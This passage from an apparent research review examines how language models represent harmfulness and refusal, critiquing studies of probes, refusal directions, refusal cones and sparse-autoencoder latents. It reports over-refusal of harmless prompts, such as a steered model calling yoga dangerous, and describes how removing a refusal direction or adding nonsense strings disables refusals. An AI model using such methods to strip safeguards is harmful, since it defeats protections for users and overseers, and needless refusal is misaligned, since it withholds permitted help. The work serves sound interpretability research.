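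Matching the words made the task much harder to learn. On several public safety datasets, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B was close to its best score after 32 labelled examples. On the matched datasets, probes began near chance and needed far more examples. With enough examples, the probes improved steadily with model size in all five model families that Wu and Wei tested. A probe that depended only on which words were present would probably improve little with model size, so the trend suggests that larger models represent something about the request more clearly than smaller ones do.

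The pairs contain cues to which request is harmful. Even after a correction, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless one by 7,377. Claude also wrote both versions, and may have made requests harmless in recognisable ways. Many pairs came from the same original request. Wu and Wei kept the two prompts in each pair together when they divided the data, but they didn't keep all the pairs from one original request together, so some test prompts may closely resemble training prompts.

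XSTest is a smaller, hand-written test. It pairs, for example, a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), Tsatsos trained probes on these prompts in four *base models*, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants. Each test used a type of prompt that the probe had not seen in training. Tsatsos then tested the probes on OR-Bench, which includes both toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, and on ordinary Alpaca instructions. The last three columns show the percentage of prompts flagged.

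| Classifier | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Toxic | Harmless but alarming | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B probe | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67 | 29 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B probe | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59 | 35 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B probe | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70 | 42 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B probe | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81 | 29 | 0 |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – | – |

On XSTest, all four probes clearly beat the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, their advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and they flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. The probes flagged almost no ordinary instructions, so these false alarms come from the prompts' sensitive subject matter or alarming tone. Some may be labelling errors, since OR-Bench's own moderation process determined which prompts were labelled safe.

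Thresholds transferred worse than rankings. A threshold that Tsatsos set on XSTest caught 90 percent of the unsafe prompts there but only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, so their figures probably make the loss of information look larger than it was, but the false alarms on Dolly show that the threshold was not the only problem.

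A probe may also beat a word-count classifier without working out what a request asks for. A classifier trained on 450 prompts learns nothing about words that appear in none of them, but a probe can draw on what the model learned in pretraining, including which words have similar meanings. It may therefore recognise a dangerous subject from words that were not in the training prompts. A fairer comparison would give the text-only classifier some of that knowledge. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for a different property, the capabilities a model needs to carry out a request. On misleadingly worded requests, the accuracy of probes on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 94 to 60 percent. A classifier that used sentence embeddings from another language model fell from 84 to 37 percent, and one based on word counts fell from 83 to 39. The probes therefore relied partly on surface cues, but also on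 information that neither text classifier captured.

### New sources and new versions of a model

Probes seem to transfer better to a new source when they are trained on more varied data. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes on all but one of 13 benchmarks and tested them on the one left out. They cite an earlier study by Fomin in which this kind of test lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.16 compared with testing on familiar datasets. This loss is substantial but much smaller than the collapse Wang and colleagues reported after training on a single pair of datasets.

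A short instruction after the prompt, asking the model to classify the input, reduced the loss, raising average AUROC on unseen datasets by up to about 0.04. The unexplained labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign" in the two models where the gain was clear, so the gain does not come from telling the model to look for harm. In Gemma-4-12B, the instruction made the differences between malicious and benign prompts point in more similar directions across datasets, and AUROC on a source left out of training rose from 0.74 to 0.93. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect actual harm.

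Li and colleagues ran a stricter test of transfer to a new source. They trained harm probes on HarmBench and Alpaca requests, fixed every setting, and then scored 800 prompts from Aegis 2.0, a public moderation dataset. The probes had AUROCs of 0.873 to 0.886 across the four models, while a word-count classifier trained on the same requests reached only 0.607. Both the safe and unsafe test prompts came from Aegis, so the probes could not have separated them by differences between collections. Unfamiliar words put the word-count classifier at a disadvantage, as in Tsatsos's study, but the result shows that a probe trained on two mismatched collections can still rank new prompts well.

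The audit found no such success with *code-switched* prompts, which mix English with another language. Probes trained on English had AUROCs of 0.36 to 0.61 across ten languages and four models, and training on all ten languages changed the average by less than 0.01. Something other than language mixing probably caused the poor scores, because those for English itself were just as close to chance, at 0.47 to 0.58. The result is therefore weak evidence against the harm signals that other teams found in fully translated requests.

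A harm direction can also move when developers train a model further. Tsatsos applied each base model's probe, unchanged, to two successors: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger R1 model. The harm direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

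Simple geometry explains most of this. If the difference between harmful and harmless prompts has length *L* and rotates by an angle *θ*, the old probe still measures a difference of *L* cos *θ*. At 30 degrees, that is 87 percent of the original. If the scores are normally distributed and their spread stays the same, an AUROC of 0.93 falls only to about 0.90. The old probes did better on the reasoning models, keeping 88 to 98 percent of the separation available to a newly trained probe.

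Tsatsos also computed 38 directions from properties unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How", and most of them rotated about as much as the harm direction in the reasoning models. A low cosine between two models' harm directions is therefore poor evidence that a probe will fail to transfer from one model to the other.

These probes detect more than individual words, since they separate prompts that share alarming vocabulary and can rank prompts from unfamiliar sources. But they often detect something closer to a sensitive subject or an apparent threat than to whether the request would cause harm.

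### Predicting the reply instead of the request

A probe can correctly identify a request as harmful without predicting whether the model's reply will be unsafe. In one example from the audit, a user asked Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model replied, "I can't fulfill that request." Li and colleagues had trained two probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt. One, trained to predict whether the request was harmful, scored it 0.998. The other, trained to predict whether the reply would be unsafe, correctly gave it a low score of 0.069.

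The team trained the second kind of probe on each of the four models, using 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful. Other language models judged whether each reply was unsafe. No request appeared in both the training and test data.

| Model | Unsafe replies | AUROC, all requests | AUROC, harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 0.983 | 0.973 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52 | 0.938 | 0.898 |
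| Qwen3-8B | 42 | 0.889 | 0.850 |
| Mistral-7B | 174 | 0.899 | 0.810 |

The last column matters most, because recognising harmful requests is enough to raise the score on the full set. Suppose that all 49 of Llama's unsafe replies were to harmful requests. A probe that perfectly identified harmful requests, but had no other information about the reply, would rank these 49 cases above the 500 harmless requests and tie them with the 451 harmful requests that received safe replies. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC would be

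(500 + ½ × 451) / 951 ≈ 0.76.

Among harmful requests alone, a probe that detected only whether a request is harmful would score 0.5. The scores of 0.81 to 0.97 show that activations at the end of the prompt contain information about the coming reply beyond whether the request is harmful. This agrees with what Zhao, Huang and colleagues found at the same token.

Models answer some kinds of harmful request more readily than others, so a probe could do well by learning which topics usually get an unsafe reply, without detecting a decision to refuse. The comparison with word counts does not rule this out because it covered only harmful input. A reply can also be safe without being a refusal, for instance when the model misunderstands the request. With only 42 to 52 unsafe replies in three of the models, a few wrong judgements could noticeably change the scores.

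How useful a probe appears also depends on what it is compared with. In an earlier part of the audit, Li and colleagues found that probes beat a list of refusal phrases by an average of 0.39 in AUROC, but did about as well as safety classifiers that read the finished reply, at 0.83 to 0.84. In another test, which varied the persona in the conversation, the length of Llama's reply predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.728 for the probe. Without a comparison to this uninteresting cue, researchers could have taken the probe's 0.728 as evidence that it had found something about safety.

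### When the model does not use what a probe detects

A probe may detect harm perfectly by using information that the model doesn't use when deciding whether to refuse. In the two-dimensional example from the start of this report, the harmful chat requests were at (5, 3) and (4, 5), and the harmless ones at (1, 0) and (0, 2). A probe that uses only the first number separates them perfectly. But suppose the model refuses whenever the second number is above 2.5. Setting the first number to zero would then stop the probe from separating the requests, but leave every refusal unchanged.

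Tsatsos found harm signals in base models, which developers have not yet trained as chat assistants, and so did Wu and Wei. Base models do refuse some requests, but most refusal training comes later. A model could learn to represent dangerous subjects by predicting text about crime, medicine or violence, even if it never learns to refuse requests about them. Later training might connect refusal to that representation, or it might connect refusal to other cues and leave the representation in place.

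Interventions can distinguish these cases, but the audit's attempt was inconclusive. Li and colleagues used three methods to estimate how strongly an internal direction affected each reply, and required all three to rank the prompts similarly. This requirement failed in all four models, and one method's rankings had almost no correlation with the other two. The same requirement also failed in a separate check where interventions changed refusal rates by 71 percentage points in Llama and 46 in Gemma. The disagreement is therefore better evidence about the methods than about whether the models use the direction.

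If a chat model refused the same harmless OR-Bench prompts that its harm probe flagged, and answered the toxic ones that the probe missed, the probe and the refusals would probably depend on some of the same information. Tsatsos did not record refusals, so we don't yet know whether the models would also refuse the 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that the probes flagged.

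## Is refusal controlled by a single direction inside the model?

The best evidence for the unified account comes from experiments that change an internal signal and check whether refusals change with it, rather than from probes. Arditi and colleagues found such evidence in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

For each model, they computed difference-in-means directions from 128 harmful instructions, pooled from four public collections, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. They computed one direction at each layer for each token between the instruction and the reply, then kept the one that best controlled refusal on other prompts with little effect on other behaviour.

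Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. The effect of removal was fairly specific, since most models still scored about the same on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic. However, accuracy consistently fell on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

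One experiment suggests that a model also uses the direction when researchers don't alter its activations. Some strings of nonsense text stop a model from refusing. In Qwen 1.8B, one such string reduced activation along the direction to the level seen for harmless requests, while random strings of the same length did not. The experiment tested only one such string in one small model.

### What "necessary and sufficient" can mean

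Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. It is sufficient because adding it produces refusals, but other directions could be sufficient too. It is necessary in that most refusals stop without it, but the same might be true of any other step in the same process. The team chose the direction for its effects, so its success shows that such a direction exists but not that it is the only one. They describe the work as an existence proof and accept that the direction might represent harm or danger.

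The class of harmful prompts also covers many kinds of harm, so the direction averages whatever signals they produce. Suppose there are *n* unrelated kinds of harmful request in equal numbers, and each moves the activation the same distance in its own direction, perpendicular to the others. Removing the averaged direction then removes only 1/*n* of each kind's signal. With two kinds, each loses half its signal, and the averaged direction could easily look necessary for both, but with ten kinds each loses only a tenth, and the model should still refuse most of the requests.

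The actual effect was large, so the different harms probably share a substantial component, although it need not be a concept of harm.

Removing the direction also weakened refusal less when the Llama 2 models had their default system prompt, which spells out safety rules. After the removal, the three models gave harmful answers to 61 to 80 percent of test requests without the prompt, but to fewer than a quarter with it. The Qwen models, whose default prompt is minimal, showed no such drop. In Llama 2, something besides this direction seems to support refusal when the system prompt is present.

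### Cones of refusal directions

A single direction can be spread over many entries of a model's activation. For example, the vector (0.8, 0.6) is one direction, but it uses both entries of a two-entry activation. Some objections to a single refusal direction are weak because they overlook this. *Refusal Steering* (2025) found that a steering vector in the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next was spread over many entries, and took this as evidence against a one-dimensional account.

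Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, plotted the activations of six models with up to about 3 billion parameters and concluded that refusal is nonlinear and multidimensional. The plots show that harmful and harmless prompts form clusters, but they don't show what causes a refusal. The only linear method in the paper separated the prompts best in the first layer of Qwen2-0.5B, where the separation is more likely to come from differences in vocabulary than from a decision to refuse.

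Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) presented a more serious challenge in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They used optimisation to search seven models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, for directions that control refusal with little effect on harmless replies. The loss of accuracy on TruthfulQA was about 40 percent smaller with these directions than with the difference-in-means direction, so the difference-in-means direction seems to carry something besides refusal.

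They then searched for whole regions of such directions, called *concept cones*. A cone with *N* dimensions contains every vector of the form

λ₁**b**₁ + λ₂**b**₂ + … + λ_N **b**_N, where every λ is at least 0 and at least one is greater than 0.

The basis vectors **b** have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. If they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone contains those two directions and every direction between them. The weights cannot be negative because a reversed direction would reduce refusal instead of increasing it. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested.

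A single mechanism could produce a cone of refusal directions. Suppose a later layer triggers a refusal whenever an activation scores above 3 along the direction (0.8, 0.6). A harmless request at (1, 0) scores 0.8. Adding five units along (1, 0) raises the score to 4.8, and adding five units along (0, 1) raises it to 3.8. Both additions would cause a refusal by raising the same score, even though their directions are perpendicular.

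A single score could also explain why larger cones are less reliable. If the harm signal lies along the scoring direction, removing a direction whose cosine with it is *c* lowers the score by a fraction *c*². If the scoring direction runs through the middle of a five-dimensional cone, removing a basis vector lowers the score by 20 percent, while removing a direction drawn uniformly at random from the cone lowers it by about 70 percent on average. Removing most directions in the cone would therefore suppress refusal, but removing one near the edge often would not.

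Wollschläger and colleagues saw a similar pattern. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions had little effect, and they note that the basis vectors, which form the edges, tend to deteriorate first.

Another of their results is harder to explain with a single score. In Gemma-2-2B, different directions from a four-dimensional cone seemed to work best on different prompts. Using a few of these directions affected more prompts than sampling the same number of replies with one direction. This advantage disappeared as the number of samples grew, so the directions may differ only slightly in what they affect.

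### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

Removing one direction from an activation doesn't change its position along any perpendicular direction at that layer, but it can change that position at later layers. Suppose an activation is (3, 1) and the next layer adds the first number to the second, giving (3, 4). Setting the first number to zero beforehand gives (0, 1), so the second number is 1 rather than 4.

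Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction in Gemma-2-2B that was perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, but removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard, *representational independence*. Let **x** be the activation at some layer, and let **x**₋ᵤ and **x**₋ᵥ be the activations there when direction **u** or **v** has been removed throughout. The two directions are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

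cos(**x**₋ᵤ, **v**) = cos(**x**, **v**) and cos(**x**₋ᵥ, **u**) = cos(**x**, **u**).

Wollschläger and colleagues treat two directions as independent if removing either one does not change how strongly the activations express the other. They found several directions that came close to this standard and affected refusal far more than random directions did, although the effect declined as they searched for more. In Gemma-2-2B, removing several of these directions together had a larger effect than removing one. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not increase the effect. The researchers conclude that several independent mechanisms control refusal.

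That conclusion does not follow from the definition. Two directions can have no effect on each other and still both affect a third quantity. For example, a later layer might add two independent numbers and trigger a refusal when the sum is high enough. Removing both numbers would then have more effect than removing one, but there would still be only one decision, as the shared-output account predicts. The search also ignored the last tenth of the layers, because requiring independence there constrained the output too much, so the directions could merge in those layers.

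The team also optimised all the directions to produce the same target replies, and had generated the target refusals with the original difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms are. Because the directions were all selected for producing the same text, they are not good evidence of different concepts.

### Smaller directions that feed a dominant one

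Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for directions that a model acquires when it learns to refuse. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, already a chat model, to refuse harmful requests disguised, for example, as fiction or role-play. They then fitted a linear map from the activations before this training to those after it, and split the change into perpendicular directions ordered by size.

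The largest, which they call the dominant direction, accurately predicted refusals in later layers and responded mainly to harmful subject matter. Smaller directions responded to the disguises:

- One responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical" and worked against the dominant direction in a later layer.
- Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play prompts, and strengthened the dominant direction.
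- A third responded to prompts that set up an imaginary scene and also told the model to begin its reply cheerfully. Without this direction, the model no longer refused requests with that disguise but still refused other kinds.

The last result is the clearest sign in these experiments of a cue that depends on context. The cues affect a common dominant direction, so the pattern fits the shared-output account better than the idea that refusal comes from entirely separate heuristics.

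But the training data contained specific kinds of disguise, so it is unsurprising that the model learned to recognise them. The method also detects only what the extra training changed. If Llama already had a general concept of harm, as Pan and colleagues think possible for features such as toxicity, the method might miss it.

The number of directions also depended on the type of training. A single direction accounted for most of the change at the last layer when the model learned from examples of refusals, but the number kept rising towards the output when it learned from pairs of better and worse replies. Pan and colleagues suggest that the second method produces more varied replies. Some of the directions in late layers may therefore reflect different ways of wording an answer instead of different reasons for refusing.

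### Features that stay silent until others are suppressed

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find individual latents that refusals depend on. Across 861 harmful requests, they found 2,538 such latents in Gemma-2-2B and 110 in Llama-3.1-8B. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen active latents changed almost no refusals.

Many of the latents that Prakash and colleagues identified were inactive when the model refused normally (1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama). Suppressing all the identified latents made refusal fail on about 280 requests in Gemma and about 600 in Llama, but suppressing only the active ones reduced those numbers to 103 and 372. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the inactive latents become active when others are suppressed and take over their role in refusal, which researchers call the *hydra effect*.

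In Llama, most of these dormant latents are unlikely to be spare harm detectors. About 70 percent of them switched on at the marker that opens every text. The model reads from left to right, so its activation at that marker cannot contain information about the request that follows. These latents could instead support something that later processing needs for every request, or their activation could be a side effect of suppressing so many other latents.

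In Gemma, the dormant latents switched on at a wider range of tokens, so some could be real backups. Strengthening them at the opening marker led Gemma to describe meditation as "a serious and potentially harmful practice". Because the marker comes before the request, the effect looks more like a general increase in readiness to refuse than the detection of harm.

The number of latents is also a poor measure of the number of concepts. About 31 percent of Llama's dormant latents had labels that mentioned punctuation or programming. When three annotators assigned harm categories to a sample of Llama latents, their majority choice matched the kinds of prompt that activated the latent only 13 percent of the time. Prakash and colleagues also cite a finding that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30 percent of their latents.

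### Do many directions mean many concepts?

Several directions may affect refusal because they represent different concepts, because they all influence one later computation, or because some are backup copies of others. These explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Removing one direction | Removing several | Later processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different concepts | Refusal fails for some kinds of request | It fails for more kinds | At least partly different |
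| One later computation | Refusal weakens for all kinds | It weakens further for all kinds | The same |
| Backup copies | Little changes | Refusal fails | A spare copy takes over |

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) provides the best evidence for one later computation. The team obtained refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B by difference in means and by two kinds of training. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosines of 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, the team traced which connections between later components carried its effect.

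About a tenth of the connections reproduced 85 percent of a vector's effect on the model's choice of tokens. The sets of connections for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90 percent or more, and a set found with one vector also worked for the others. Random sets twice as large reproduced less than 10 percent of the effect.

Vectors with low cosines can work in the same way if later layers respond to only a small part of each. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.10 can share a component about a third as long as each vector. In support of this explanation, Cheng and colleagues found that most of a vector's effect remained when they set at least 85 percent of its entries to zero, and that the entries that mattered overlapped between vectors more than expected by chance.

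However, they traced the effects of artificial steering at one layer per model, not how ordinary refusals arise. Any vector that turns an answer into a refusal must eventually influence the components that choose the opening words. Kazei found an extreme case in a small model's refusals of unanswerable questions. The refusal direction broke down into several latents related to the wording of refusals, but only one of them caused the refusals, by promoting an opening such as "As". Different vectors could therefore converge on the same later components even if they represent several concepts earlier in the network.

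Other experiments support the idea of backup copies. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) tested four models and found that 28 to 48 percent of the components before the steering point could reproduce 88 to 101 percent of the full steering effect. In two models, the remaining components could also steer refusal weakly, so they seem to carry a weaker version of the same signal.

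In models that write out their reasoning before they answer, that text can also affect refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that steering had less effect on refusal when the written reasoning stayed fixed, and that reasoning written under steering affected the final reply even after the steering had stopped. A direction in the activations is therefore only part of what controls refusal in these models. But the reasoning and the activations could still express the same judgement, so this result can be explained without a second concept.

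The clearest evidence for different concepts would be a direction that controls refusal for one kind of harm but not others. Wollschläger and colleagues mostly report averages over their whole test set, which cannot show this. Pan and colleagues found a selective effect, but for a type of disguise rather than a type of harm. When Joad and colleagues compared directions for different types of refusal, adding any of them had similar effects. It is also unclear to what extent different search methods find the same directions. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) uses another method to identify multidimensional refusal subspaces in Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, but leaves their relation to those found by other methods for future work.

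Most of these experiments used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and several of the most detailed used models with 2 or 3 billion, so the number of directions may be different in larger models. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models' activations have more room for perpendicular directions. Activations have 5,120 entries in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest. A larger model could therefore have more directions that control refusal without having more concepts of what to refuse.

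## Do refusals given for different reasons share a mechanism?

Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so their result is weak evidence about refusals for other reasons. Chat models also decline when a question has no known answer, when a request leaves out something essential, or when a task needs abilities they lack. If the unified account is right, the signals for these reasons should match long before the model starts to word its reply, rather than only late, as the shared-output account predicts.

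### Eleven types of refusal

Joad and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B-Chat. They collected eleven sets of prompts that a model should not simply answer. Seven sets concern safety or professional boundaries, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified advice. The other four cover incomplete requests, questions with no definite answer, tasks that a text model cannot perform, and questions that treat the model as a person.

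Some of the replies are only borderline refusals. For example, when a user asked where to take a friend for dinner, the model asked what the friend liked. The team's classifier counted this reply as a refusal, but human annotators disagreed about such cases.

For each type, the team computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 of these prompts and 32 benign ones, using activations from just before the reply. Two samples of the same type gave nearly identical directions in Gemma, with average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. For different types, they describe cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical. Only 18 of the 55 pairs actually fall in that range, while 26 are higher and 11 are lower. Averages calculated from the published values show a clearer pattern:

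| Types compared | Pairs | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Two safety types | 21 | 0.71 |
| Two other types | 6 | 0.64 |
| A safety type and another type | 28 | 0.42 |

A cosine near 0.5 is weaker evidence of a shared signal than it looks, because ten of the eleven directions use benign prompts from the same pool. Suppose the mean activations for two types of refused prompt and for the benign prompts form an equilateral triangle. Both directions start at the benign mean, so they are 60 degrees apart and their cosine is 0.5, even though the two types of refused prompt are no more similar to each other than either is to the benign prompts.

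The published values suggest that the choice of benign prompts raised the cosines. For two of the safety types, the refused and benign prompts came from the same dataset. The directions for these two types have average cosines of 0.24 and 0.12 with the four non-safety types. The average is 0.51 for the other five safety types, whose refused and benign prompts came from different datasets. Part of what those five directions share with the non-safety types may therefore be a difference between datasets.

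The name of one of the seven safety types, over-refusal, is also misleading, because according to Joad and colleagues' description of the data, its refused prompts are the unsafe ones from XSTest. They tested refusals of harmless prompts separately, on Gemma. They subtracted the mean for harmless prompts that the model answered from the mean for harmless prompts that it refused, and the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with the usual refusal direction.

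The usual refusal direction mixes harm with refusal, so a fairer comparison computes the direction from harmful prompts alone. The difference between harmful prompts that Gemma refused and those it answered had a cosine of 0.28 with the over-refusal direction. Sampling noise does not explain the low value, because repeated estimates of each direction agreed with cosines of 0.77 or more. Mistaken and justified refusals therefore look surprisingly different just before the reply. If all refusals depended on one signal at that point, the two directions should have been much closer.

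### Why steering along any direction seems to do the same thing

Joad and colleagues then added each direction to the models' activations and counted refusals on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that each model initially refused half of each kind. They report that the directions had nearly identical effects, acting as a single control for refusal.

At the steering strengths used for the main results, however, Gemma refused at least 92 percent of both harmful and harmless prompts with every direction, so the directions could not differ much in how many refusals they produced. The exceptions came from the direction for incomplete requests. With it, Llama refused 65 percent of harmful prompts and 70 percent of harmless ones, while Qwen refused 50 and 47 percent, about as many as without steering.

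Lower strengths reveal differences in Gemma too. The table shows the share of harmless prompts refused.

| Steering strength | Seven safety directions | Four other directions |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 21–29% | 20–24% |
| Second | 56–82% | 38–40% |
| Third | 96–100% | 47–71% |
| Highest | 98–100% | 88–97% |

The figures in the first row are well below the 50 percent that Gemma should have refused without steering, so this test may have used different prompts or labels. That would not affect the comparison between the two columns. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the near-identical rates appear only at high strength.

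These differences don't rule out a single mechanism. As in the refusal cone example, different directions could all raise one score in a later layer, each in proportion to its cosine with the direction used to compute that score. A direction with half the cosine would need twice the strength to have the same effect, so its curve would have the same shape but be stretched along the strength axis. The table shows roughly this pattern, since the results for the non-safety directions at the third strength resemble those for the safety directions at the second, which is half as strong.

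A further test of this explanation is to compare which harmless prompts the model refuses, since refusal rates only measure how many. If two directions act through one score, they should make the model refuse mostly the same harmless prompts when their strengths are set to produce the same number of refusals. If they act through separate mechanisms, the direction for incomplete requests should affect vague prompts first, and the direction for crime should first affect prompts that sound criminal.

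### What happens when a direction is removed

In the main results, removing the direction for a single type usually stopped few refusals on a pooled test of all eleven types. It stopped at most 14 percent in Gemma and 14 to 39 percent in Llama. In Qwen, eight of the eleven directions each stopped less than 13 percent when removed, but the other three each stopped about half or more. The paper also reports that removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven types stopped 70 to 87 percent of refusals, and concludes that the types share a core.

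The appendix gives much lower figures for that mixture. Averaged over five random samples, it stopped 35 percent of refusals in Qwen, 38 percent in Llama and 46 percent in Gemma. The main text's figure for Qwen instead matches a direction computed from a fixed set of prompts from one safety dataset, which is not a mixture of types. Its figures for Gemma and Llama match the best of five samples drawn by a different method.

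The lower averages still count in favour of a shared component. Suppose each type's direction is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, with all the parts perpendicular and equal in length. Any two types then have a cosine of 0.5, and removing one type's direction takes away half of the shared signal. Removing the average of eleven directions takes away 11/12 of it, because the separate parts mostly cancel in the average. If the types had nothing in common, removing the average would take away only 1/11 of each type's signal, by the earlier calculation for unrelated harms, so a mixture should do badly.

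But something other than the type of refusal also affects these results. The fixed set of prompts that worked well in Qwen came from the same dataset as one of the eleven types. Random samples from that dataset gave directions with an average cosine of 0.98 in Gemma, so the direction from the fixed set and the direction from that type should be almost interchangeable. Yet one stopped 76 percent of refusals in Gemma and the other 2 percent. Until someone explains this difference, the failure of single-type directions is poor evidence that each type has its own mechanism.

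A more direct test is to remove a safety direction and see whether refusals on other grounds stop. In one test on Gemma, removal stopped 85 to 100 percent of refusals in each safety category and 55 to 66 percent in each of the other categories. In the pooled test, removing the direction derived from the fixed safety set stopped 96 percent of safety refusals and 25 percent of the others. The overlap was larger in the first test, but in both, refusals on other grounds depended partly on a safety direction and partly on something else.

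### How much do the types share inside a sparse autoencoder?

Joad and colleagues attribute the similar effects of steering to a core of SAE latents shared by all types of refusal, alongside a tail of specialised latents for each type. Some of their evidence does not test whether the types share latents. They selected latents for each type, rebuilt its direction from them, and found average cosines of 0.85 to 0.97 with the original. This shows that the selected latents describe each direction well, but two types with no latents in common could produce the same result.

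The overlap between types is more relevant. At each of three layers in Gemma, the team ranked 16,384 latents by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered ones, and kept the top 1,000 for each type. They report that 878 to 893 latents, depending on the layer, appeared in all eleven lists. These counts cannot be right, because any latent in all eleven lists must also be in every pair of lists, and the smallest overlaps between two lists were 787, 767 and 731 at the three layers.

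Even the smallest of these overlaps is large, because two random lists of 1,000 would share only about 61 latents. But the length of the lists may have inflated the overlaps. Khindkar and Povarova report that only about 91 latents are active at a time in an SAE of the same kind at Gemma's middle layer. If fewer than 1,000 latents were more active on the refused prompts of some type, latents with no difference in activity would fill the rest of the list, and these could easily be the same ones for every type. Comparing only the ten highest-ranked latents for each type, which the team used for steering, would avoid this problem.

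It is also unclear what the shared latents represent. The team had another language model label each latent from the prompts that activated it most. It labelled one latent "Malware and doxxing requests" from prompts about crime, but "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" from prompts asking for tasks the model being studied could not perform. This latent could represent a general concept of what to refuse, or it could prepare the opening of a refusal, since the team read the activations immediately before the reply. They suggest repeating the analysis at earlier tokens.

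### Not knowing and not being willing

Son and colleagues controlled the content of the prompts much more closely. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts that share a topic and sentence structure. In one set, each prompt asks how to find a phone number:

- for a character in an invented novel, which the model should refuse because no such number exists
- for a named person in the user's apartment building, which it should refuse to protect privacy
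- for the Library of Congress, the answerable counterpart of the first request
- for the building's management office, the harmless counterpart of the second

They kept only the sets in which all six models refused the first two prompts and answered the others. The models were Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

The directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 a quarter to halfway through the network. Each direction was computed with its own answerable prompts, so the similarity cannot come from a shared benign mean. Two newer models gave similar values, 0.78 in Qwen3.5-9B and 0.72 in Gemma 3 12B. On 125 further sets based on XSTest, the value in Qwen3.5-9B was 0.76.

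The answerable prompts may still have introduced the same difference into both kinds of pair. In the example, both pairs replace a named individual with an institution, partly because the instructions for writing the answerable prompts favoured public institutions for both kinds. This shared change would make the two directions more similar, whether or not the model refused.

To test whether shared sentence structure explained the similarity, Son and colleagues compared activations for the refused and answerable prompts. The two kinds of refused prompt were slightly less alike than the two kinds of answerable prompt. This counts against shared sentence structure, but it does not rule out a change common to both pairs, which would affect the directions even if it left the refused prompts less alike.

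### Why do probes transfer better one way?

Probes transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than in the other direction. A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their harmless counterparts was 80 to 86 percent accurate on knowledge refusals, while transfer from knowledge refusals to safety refusals was 58 to 63 percent accurate. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more heavily than knowledge refusals on what the two kinds share.

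Part of this gap exists simply because knowledge refusals are easier to separate from their counterparts. In Llama, probes trained and tested on the same kind of refusal reached 95 percent for knowledge and 82 percent for safety. Almost any partly relevant direction would therefore do better on knowledge refusals than on safety refusals.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Assume that the scores are normally distributed with equal spread and that each probe has a well-placed threshold. A probe with accuracy *A* then has a sensitivity *d′* of 2*z*(*A*). If a probe transferred to the other kind keeps a fraction *r* of the sensitivity that a probe trained on that kind would have, then for Llama's safety probe

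*r* = *z*(0.847) / *z*(0.947) ≈ 0.63.

With the same *r* in the other direction, the knowledge probe should reach

Φ(0.63 × *z*(0.818)) ≈ 0.72

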